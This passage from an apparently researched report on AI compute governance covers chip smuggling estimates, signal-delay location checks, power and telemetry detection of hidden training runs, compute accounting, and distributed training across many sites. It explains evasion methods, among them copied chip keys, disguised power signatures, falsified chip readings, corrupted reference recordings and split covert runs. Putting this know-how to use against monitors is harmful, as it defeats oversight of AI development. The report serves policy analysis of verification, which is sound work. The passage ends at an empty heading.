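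A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the second step matters. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and the middle of that range is 75% of the alleged amount. The simplified version counts that 75%, half of the Megaspeed gap, as a guess, and all of the smaller cases. Multiplying the sum by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports, leaves about 153,000 H100e of credible allegations.

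| Share of diversion detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the spread comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at 10–80% with a median of 25%. (One of its notes gives the top of the range as 60%, which would raise the lowest total in the table to about 255,000.) Epoch AI based the median partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. These comparisons are reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

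The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't need a detection rate for diversion. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

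The volume per seller is the main weakness here, as it could vary by a factor of nearly 60. Journalists have seen the sellers' listings and some contracts, but sellers may exaggerate their stock or advertise chips they don't yet have. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, and called the data "patchy and likely unreliable."

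For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch gives more weight to the diversion method. This is because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which makes the combined estimate look a little more certain than it probably is.

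Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS covered 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended the CNAS work to 2025. The table gives medians and 90% ranges as Epoch AI reports them.

| Quantity smuggled | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
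| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved fewer old A100s in 2024 and more Blackwell chips in 2025, so its average smuggled chip provides more compute. The estimates overlap, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. If CNAS is wrong about the typical seller, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

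The low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100e, would be enough for 18 clusters of 16,000 H100e, each able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. But many buyers got only a few hundred chips, so 18 such clusters may not exist. Someone buying 250 chips at a time would need 64 orders to collect 16,000, and would risk exposure with each one. A fake or complicit cloud company is a much better source because it can place one very large order that looks normal.

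Large orders attract more attention from sellers. One $120 million order for 2,400 H100s triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still includes those chips in its list of diversions. Servers can be moved after an inspection on the day of installation, so several proposals would have the chips provide evidence of their location.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

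A location check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

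Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 3 milliseconds. If the signal traveled by fiber, the chip must be within 300 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds or more by fiber. A radio or laser link through the air is faster and could cut this to about 13 milliseconds, which is still far more than 3.

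Cables take indirect routes, and routers and the chip's own processing add time. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If the reply from Johor took 25 milliseconds, the monitor couldn't tell whether the chip was in China or on a slow network. The monitor therefore needs trusted servers close to honest customers, and should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

The location estimate is precise to perhaps a few hundred kilometers, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. It would be less reliable near a border. It would also be little help against an American company hiding a training run from an American regulator, because the chips would be in the expected country.

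Someone who wants to cheat has several options:

- **Copying the key.** If an attacker extracts a chip's secret key, a small computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in China. This is the most serious attack, because the monitor would see nothing wrong. It requires a flaw in the chip's security or skilled work on the hardware, possibly for each chip separately.
- **Forwarding the question.** A computer in Singapore without the key could pass the random number on to the chip in China. This fails because the signal still has to make the journey.
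- **Changing the software.** An owner could replace the program that answers the checks, so the chip should refuse software that its manufacturer hasn't signed. Researchers regularly find ways around such protections in other devices.
- **Taking over the server.** If the attacker controls the trusted server or its clock, the measured delay means nothing.
- **Not answering.** The owner can disconnect the chip from the internet.

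The operator of a covert cluster would probably choose the last option, having good reason to stay offline anyway. A chip that stops reporting helps a monitor only if somebody investigates, and chips also stop reporting when they break. If 5% failed each year (an assumed rate), the owner of 100,000 chips could plausibly report 5,000 as broken every year, and after three or four years those would be enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A monitor could prevent this by requiring owners to return broken chips or let someone witness their destruction.

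A stronger design would make a chip stop working unless it regularly passed the check, so an owner who didn't respond would lose the use of the chip. But an attacker who compromised the system could shut down honest customers' data centers. Nvidia has publicly opposed such "kill switches".

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's monitoring software

No American law yet requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. In mid-November 2026, it was one of three chip security bills lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

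The bill is less strict than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms. Signal-delay checks are one option, but periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also count. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification, because otherwise the owner can prepare. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this argument.

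The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The basic technique is simple enough to make Foster's account believable, but showing that it works does not establish that it can withstand attack.

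Nvidia already has some of the technology needed to track chips. Its data center chips have contained a secret signing key since the H100 generation, and in December 2025 the company announced software that lets customers monitor the location, power use and condition of their chips. Nvidia described the software as an optional service, so customers with nothing to hide are the most likely to use it. It could still help an honest cloud company notice that someone had moved its servers, or help a monitor if a contract or export license required its use.

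CNAS suggests doing this through existing export licenses, by requiring owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. It also wants the Commerce Department to require a notification whenever someone exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. Notifications would address resale more directly than location checks, because the government would have a continuous list of owners. But a front company could file false notifications, just as Supermicro's buyer allegedly filed false end-user documents, so the government would still need to inspect some chips.

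### Chips sold before tracking began

If a tracking scheme started now, a very large number of chips would already be in use. The world had roughly 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for nearly 1,400 clusters of 16,000 H100s each. Many of these chips have changed hands, and some have disappeared into the gray market. The Chip Security Act would mostly not cover them, because its requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad.

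Governments could ask owners to register their existing chips and then compare the registrations with Nvidia's sales records. This would probably work well for the large cloud companies, which bought directly and keep careful inventories. It would work worst for chips that went through several resellers, because the last buyer on record may have closed down. Nvidia could add location checks to H100s and later chips through a software update, but only if the owners connect the chips and accept the update.

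Chips from before 2026 should become less of a problem over time. If the world's stock of compute doubled every year, they would make up only an eighth of it after three years, even if none broke. They would also become less useful to a project trying to lead the field, although a group that only wanted to match today's models could use them for several years.

### Chips made in China

Records from Nvidia and TSMC are even less help with chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. An outsider can estimate SMIC's output from the equipment in its factories, but would also have to guess how many wafers go to AI chips and what share of the chips on each wafer work. If that share could be anywhere between 20% and 60%, that alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of three.

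Sales of high-bandwidth memory provide a partial check on Ascend production, since the chips need it and the three main suppliers know how much they have sold to Chinese customers. Stockpiles and memory from Chinese manufacturers make this check less reliable. SMIC's own records would show how many Ascend chips it has made, but a foreign monitor could get them only through a treaty, a leak or espionage.

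TSMC made some of Huawei's chips even though the United States had barred it from supplying Huawei. The orders apparently came through another customer, and CNAS noted in June 2025 that TSMC was under investigation over its role. TSMC presumably knew how many of these chips it had made, so even a perfect factory count can fail to show who is getting the chips.

The Chinese-made Ascend chips at Huawei's Horinger site alone would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, so developers there seem to have preferred Nvidia's when they could get them. A state planning a secret project might choose Chinese chips despite their slower speed and less mature software, because no foreign company would have a record of the sale.

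## Can outside signals tell training from other computing?

Satellite images and shipping records would not expose a company that trained a prohibited model on some of the chips in a large, legal data center while reporting that it only answered customers' requests there. A monitor would have to find signs of the training in the chips' electricity use, the data they exchange, or computing hours missing from the company's reports.

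### The power pattern of a training run

The chips in a large training run work in step because they must all exchange results before any can start the next batch of data. They draw close to their maximum power while computing and much less during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that absorbs these swings, puts the drop for an H100 at 80% within milliseconds. An H100 draws up to 700 W, so if 32,000 of them paused together, the cluster's demand would fall by about 18 MW and recover moments later.

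*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements from a real training job on H100 racks. Most of the variation in power draw occurs at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Training also causes longer dips when the cluster pauses to save a copy of the model. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), these dips last tens of seconds, and inference does not produce similar patterns.

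Chips that work independently cause much smaller swings. If each of the 32,000 chips spent half its time at 700 W and half at 140 W, but switched at random moments, the highs and lows would mostly cancel. Their total power would typically vary by about 50 kW (280 W × √32,000), or 0.3% of the synchronized swing.

| Workload | What the machines do | Typical power use of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
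| Large training run | Compute and exchange results in step | Regular swings every 0.3 to 5 seconds, with longer dips |
| Inference | Answer requests that arrive at different times | Irregular, rising and falling with demand |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Repeat similar calculations independently | Nearly flat, day and night |
| Ordinary cloud work | Run many unrelated programs | Short swings average out, often with a daily cycle |

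### Finding the pattern with a power meter

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that these sudden power swings also reach the substation and the grid connection. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second. Ordinary utility meters would miss swings this fast because they take readings only every 15 minutes or every hour.

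Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a suitable meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. Their software splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece. It allows for slow drift in that frequency because every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip can slow the whole run.

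In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so the researchers also developed a test that combines a whole day's results and is designed to raise a false alarm on only about one day in a thousand.

They then tried eight ways of disguising a run. The only one that worked well was to vary greatly how much data the chips process between exchanges. Its most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. The disguise also made learning less efficient, and in an experiment with a small language model, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

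These detection rates may not hold at a real site. The researchers took their model of training from earlier work on grid stability, built the inference model themselves, and had no measurements from a real facility to test either model. The hidden run was also large relative to the site, normally 90% of the peak computing load and never less than 20%. At Colossus 2, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 1.5% of the chips, and the simulations don't show whether a meter for the whole site could detect a run that small. Meters on individual rows of racks would be more likely to detect it.

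Some legitimate work would also trigger the alarm, such as processing a large backlog of inference jobs in regular batches or fine-tuning small models at the site with permission. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method detects a repeating schedule but can't show which run caused it or how large the run is.

### Batteries and filler calculations

Operators have reasons to remove the pattern even if they have nothing to hide. Regular swings in power draw can resonate with turbines and transmission lines and damage them, so utilities may limit how quickly a customer's load can change. Choukse and colleagues describe several remedies, including energy storage in the racks, a minimum power level that the chip enforces, and filler calculations that keep the chips busy when they would otherwise pause. Their filler software slowed the main job by less than 5%.

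These methods are already in use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that filler software completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which the company tested on real training jobs. Nvidia has added capacitors to the power supplies of its GB300 racks. They store 65 joules per chip, enough to cover a 500 W shortfall for about an eighth of a second. In a test described in Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the capacitors cut peak grid demand by 30% and removed most of the rapid fluctuations.

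A flat power trace therefore doesn't rule out training, and it isn't suspicious either. Smoothing that satisfies a utility might still leave a faint pattern, since Kimpson and colleagues detected every simulated run in which the operator raised the power level during pauses. They did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. For such a battery, they suggest putting the meter between the battery and the chips, or metering the battery itself, which would charge and discharge in time with the training. Moving the meter would help less against filler calculations, because these even out the chips' own power use.

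### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as training. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computing, especially when the model reasons at length. Developers can run this inference on separate chips from the weight updates. Most of the cluster then looks like a chatbot service, alongside a smaller synchronized job that updates the weights.

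If 90% of the chips produce practice attempts and 10% update the weights, the synchronized part would be smaller than anything in the simulations above. The operator could also move the weight updates to a small hidden cluster, so that the declared site did only inference and occasionally loaded new weights. A rule that counted only weight updates would then miss most of the computing. Counting the practice attempts too would require the monitor to distinguish them from answers to real customers, and power measurements are poorly suited to this because the chips do the same kind of calculation for both.

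### Measuring individual chips

A monitor with access to the servers can look for the moment when a chip updates the model's weights, which never happens during ordinary inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and trained software to tell training from inference and from 25 kinds of non-AI work.

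Nvidia's chips also report their own power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings to identify training among workloads that included cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The method needs no extra equipment, but whoever controls the machine could falsify the readings. Unless the chips have tamper-proof reporting, it is therefore better suited to a cloud company checking its customers than to a government checking the cloud company.

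A third approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a probe on one H200. The software needed no examples of training, so an operator could not evade it simply by disguising training in a new way.

| Study | Main result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy across training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detection of one disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
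| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training, on nine chip models | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads |
| Kimpson | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds | No detection after the operator corrupted the reference recordings |

Diluted LoRA, the disguise in the table's first row, mixes inference with training that changes only a small set of added weights. All four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training, by 28% to 69% on average.

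Corrupted recordings are a serious problem for Kimpson's approach. Adding 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely. The software raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no warning that it had stopped detecting that training. Inspectors would need to control what the chips were running during the recordings.

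It is also unclear how well these methods would work on a large cluster. Both probe studies used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight together. Their software misidentified about 3% of other workloads as training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips and no training would produce about 3,000 false alarms. A monitor could reduce these by looking for thousands of chips that appear to be training for days, a pattern any large run would produce. But Kimpson counts a recording as training only if it contains a complete weight update, so chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning would be classified as inference.

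### Accounting for every chip-hour

With compute accounting, a monitor could avoid much of this difficulty by looking for chip-hours that the operator's reports leave unexplained:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours

Suppose a cluster of 463 H100s runs for 90 days, which gives one million chip-hours, and the operator's verified reports cover 900,000 of them. The other 100,000 chip-hours could perform about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 8-bit format at 40% utilization. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 35 million chip-hours, so this gap is only 0.3% of the total. About 350 clusters with the same gap would have to work on one model to complete the run.

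The same percentage means much more at a larger site.

| H100s or equivalent | Chip-hours in 90 days | FLOP possible with 10% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 463 | 1 million | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.11 million (Colossus 2) | 2.4 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁶ |

A fixed percentage is therefore a poor standard. Monitors would do better to set a limit in chip-hours and apply it to all of an operator's sites together. They would also need to allow for idle and broken chips, so a 10% gap by itself is not a sign of cheating.

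The reports could also be false. An operator might claim that an inference job took 900,000 chip-hours when it needed only 600,000, and use the other 300,000 for training. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning some of the reported work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If 10% of the reported jobs were false and a verifier reran 50 at random, the chance of picking no false ones would be 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. The verifier would also have to work out how many chip-hours an efficient operator should need for each job, since a real job with inflated chip-hours would still produce the right answer.

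The site's total energy use provides only a weak check on the reports. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can do the reported work efficiently and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

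hidden operations = reported operations × (highest − lowest plausible energy per reported operation) ÷ energy per hidden operation

In a hypothetical example, the operator reports 900 units of work that could plausibly take 1.0 to 1.2 joules each. If hidden work takes 0.9 joules per unit, the operator could hide 200 units, provided the chips had time to run them.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements of Nvidia A100s that, in the worst case, a verifier who monitors only energy use might be unable to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the reported work. They also found a way to hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the verifier can rerun the reported work. At Colossus 2, 5.9% of capacity would still be the equivalent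 of about 65,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

### Limiting the network

Another option is to make large training runs impractical in a data center meant for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text answers contain little data, but chips in a training run have to exchange updates for the whole model. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, an update is about one terabyte and would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. A normal training iteration takes seconds.

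The monitor would need to inspect the cables and keep watching them, but would not need to see the operator's code. An operator could respond by compressing the updates and sending them less often, as developers already do to make distributed training practical. Reinforcement learning is harder to block because attempts written as text could leave through the slow connection, although the limit would still delay new weights coming in. The limit would also interfere with legitimate services that send a lot of video, so it suits some data centers much better than others.

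### What a monitor could use now

| Tool | State in late 2026 | Main unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Detection software tested in simulations | Measurements from real sites, large batteries, permitted training |
| Readings built into chips | Available on Nvidia chips | Stopping operators from falsifying them |
| Current probe | Prototype tested on single chips | Large clusters, other chip models, new disguises |
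| Compute accounting | Proposal, with some parts under study | Trusted clusters for reruns, code designed to fool the reruns |
| Bandwidth limits | Proposal that could mostly use existing technology | Training methods that need little communication |
| Network taps | Proposal | Checking that intercepted data match the reported work |
| Activity logs on chips | Some of the necessary security features exist | Secure designs, replacing older chips |

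Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the reported work. Activity logs would come from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building meters into chips to count clock cycles or other signs of activity. It also suggests looking for features of large training runs, such as the number of chips, steady high throughput and particular patterns of communication.

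Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that work has since begun, but the 2026 experiments are still far from a working system for a large data center. Without new technology, inspectors could already visit a site, count its chips and interview staff, and whistleblower programs could operate. For an undeclared training run at a known site, the people who schedule the jobs may provide better evidence than anything a monitor can currently measure from outside.

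## How could a large run be hidden, and what traces would remain?

Hiding a training run doesn't reduce the chip-hours it needs, so it mostly changes where the evidence appears. Splitting the run over many buildings makes each one harder to find but requires buying more chips. Renting chips avoids construction but creates invoices from a supplier. The best method for an evader depends on which records the monitor can read, and a state can withhold far more of them than a company can.

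### Why separate sites have to exchange updates

Most research on evasion concerns distributed training across many sites, because it undermines the assumption that a large run needs a large building. Suppose 20 sites each hold a copy of the model and train it on a different twentieth of the data. If the sites never communicate, the developer ends up with 20 models that have each learned from only part of the data. To produce one model that has learned from all of it, the sites must regularly combine their changes to the weights. In an ordinary run, the chips do this after every batch of data, often every few seconds.

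Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V3, and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about 8 days, and the whole training about 5,000 years.

The solution is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for many batches before the sites average their changes and continue from the same weights. In the researchers' tests, waiting as long as 500 batches between exchanges cut traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. Developers can also compress the updates. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, over the internet. Its sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 7.

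Splitting training across sites wastes computing because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill, where lower ground means fewer errors. If two copies descend into neighboring valleys, their average may land on the hill between them. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight was as bad as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend gives a factor of about 1.8 at 20 sites and 6 at 10,000. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models, so these factors may be too high for a leading model.

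### Twenty sites instead of one

Scher and Thiergart imagine a run on 100,000 H100s split into 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They say that if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a state trying to break an agreement could easily afford it.

The 30% figure is illustrative, and Epoch AI's trend suggests something closer to 80%. The conclusion holds at either figure. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if splitting the run wasted nearly half of that, the model would be as good as one trained on a single cluster with 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

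A 6 MW site is smaller than any site that satellites have been shown to detect reliably, and far below the 50 MW at which PJM's utilities must report a customer. It could fit into an ordinary commercial building. The European reporting rule and the proposed American survey would cover it, but both rely on the operator to answer honestly.

Splitting the run across 20 sites would strengthen other evidence. To match what 100,000 H100s could do in one place, the developer would need 130,000 to 180,000 of them, so anyone counting chips would have a larger discrepancy to find. According to Rahman, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day, so each site would need technicians and spare parts. Each would also have its own electricians, suppliers and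 neighbors, any of whom might talk.

The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried about distributed training. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even across all their sites, and that governments can follow those companies' chip purchases. They also expect the sites to need huge amounts of new fiber-optic cable, which would be easy to track.

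The point about ownership is strong for companies but doesn't help much with a state that hides its own purchases. The point about cables is weaker, because it depends on how often the sites communicate. Sending the one-terabyte update of a trillion-weight model would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, which many businesses can already lease. Sites that exchanged updates every few hours might not need any new cable.

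### How small could the sites be?

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, simulated a much more extreme split. The developer had about two years, and each site was limited to 16 H100 equivalents and a consumer internet connection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the same limit of 16 H100 equivalents for unmonitored facilities.

Under those conditions, splitting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of using a single cluster. Splitting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require $3.8 billion of hardware. A single cluster of about 2,000 H100s could perform the larger run in two years and would cost around $100 million at Rahman's prices, so splitting it would cost nearly 40 times as much.

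The model would also be worse than its FLOP count suggests. A tiny site lacks the memory for a large model, so the developer must train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. By Rahman's adjustment for this, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as a single cluster could train with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would still break a FLOP limit, but few developers would want to pay for it.

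These numbers are uncertain because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended the results to networks up to 250 times larger. Better methods could reduce the penalty, which is already much smaller with larger sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each therefore seem a more realistic threat than thousands of sites with 16 chips each.

Internet providers would struggle to find even the tiny sites. Most traffic is encrypted, and Rahman calculates that each site could participate in a 10²⁵ FLOP run with less than 40 megabits per second, which is slower than the average American household's connection. The paper rates other measures as more useful, but less so against a state:

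| Measure | Against a company or other private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Whistleblower programs do well in the middle column because a network of hundreds of sites needs many people to install and repair it. The memory limit would close a gap in existing proposals, which define a cluster only by its speed and so allow small sites with unusually large memories. Rahman estimates the limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

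*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, though this would require more intrusive tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that if distributed training keeps scaling, the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. That seems plausible for evidence from buildings and power, but less so for evidence from chip sales, since a distributed run needs more chips.

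### The largest distributed runs so far

Companies already train leading models across several of their own data centers. Google trained its first Gemini models this way, over a network fast enough for the data centers to exchange updates after every batch. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates that the largest of these runs used roughly 50,000 to 80,000 chips. Transformer reports that Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion in deals to connect its data centers with fiber.

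These companies build in several places because no single place can supply enough power. Their campuses are still easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Training runs over the open internet are far smaller. The largest published one using DiLoCo's approach is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights that took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Rahman. That is about 0.1% of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gave the same percentage in July 2026 for the largest successful run of this kind, and noted that the run still used specialized AI chips.

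Epoch AI finds that the size of training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the groups behind them can't gather enough chips. The largest active network it found in late 2025 delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take three and a half years.

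The 0.1% figure is a poor guide to what a state could do. The public projects are small mainly because they depend on volunteers and startups, while a state could buy the chips and connect a few sites with good cables. No one has publicly shown that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP works across sites that exchange data infrequently, but there is no obvious technical barrier.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than the initial training on text, since the chips that produce practice attempts don't have to exchange updates. To train INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines or groups of machines, and the sites producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. As developers shift more compute to reinforcement learning, less of a training run may have to be in one place.

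### Could phones and laptops replace AI chips?

Tracking AI chips would be pointless if developers could train large models on ordinary devices instead. Plan A, a July 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an AI agreement between the United States and China, estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to the plan.

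A rough calculation supports the order of magnitude. Assuming people use about 6 billion such devices, 5–10% is 300 to 600 million. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, each would have to sustain 0.1 to 0.2 trillion useful operations per second. A recent phone can exceed that in short bursts, so speed alone doesn't rule the idea out.

Memory and communication are much harder problems. A trillion-weight model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so more than 100 phones with 8 gigabytes of memory each would have to share a single copy and continually exchange intermediate results. Epoch AI calculates that devices exchanging uncompressed updates in under ten minutes at typical home upload speeds could train a model of only about 600 million weights. Plan A's 5–10% may therefore be too low.

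The best precedent for computing across so many sites is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, it could in principle have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, the scale of GPT-4's training. But its computers worked on separate problems and didn't have to synchronize one set of model weights. With Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for training across 10,000 sites, the network would achieve the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Folding@home also grew by advertising for volunteers, which a covert project could hardly do.

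Ordinary devices are much better suited to inference than to training, because each can answer a question on its own. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) estimates that idle devices in American homes and businesses could add 30–40% to the country's usable inference capacity. These devices could help somebody run a stolen or finished model, but they wouldn't replace a training cluster.

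Gaming computers are a more serious concern than phones, since their graphics cards are closer to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring these computers would be a major privacy problem, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone pooling very large numbers of them. As a fallback under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, governments could cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten says production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

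### Factories, military bases and tunnels

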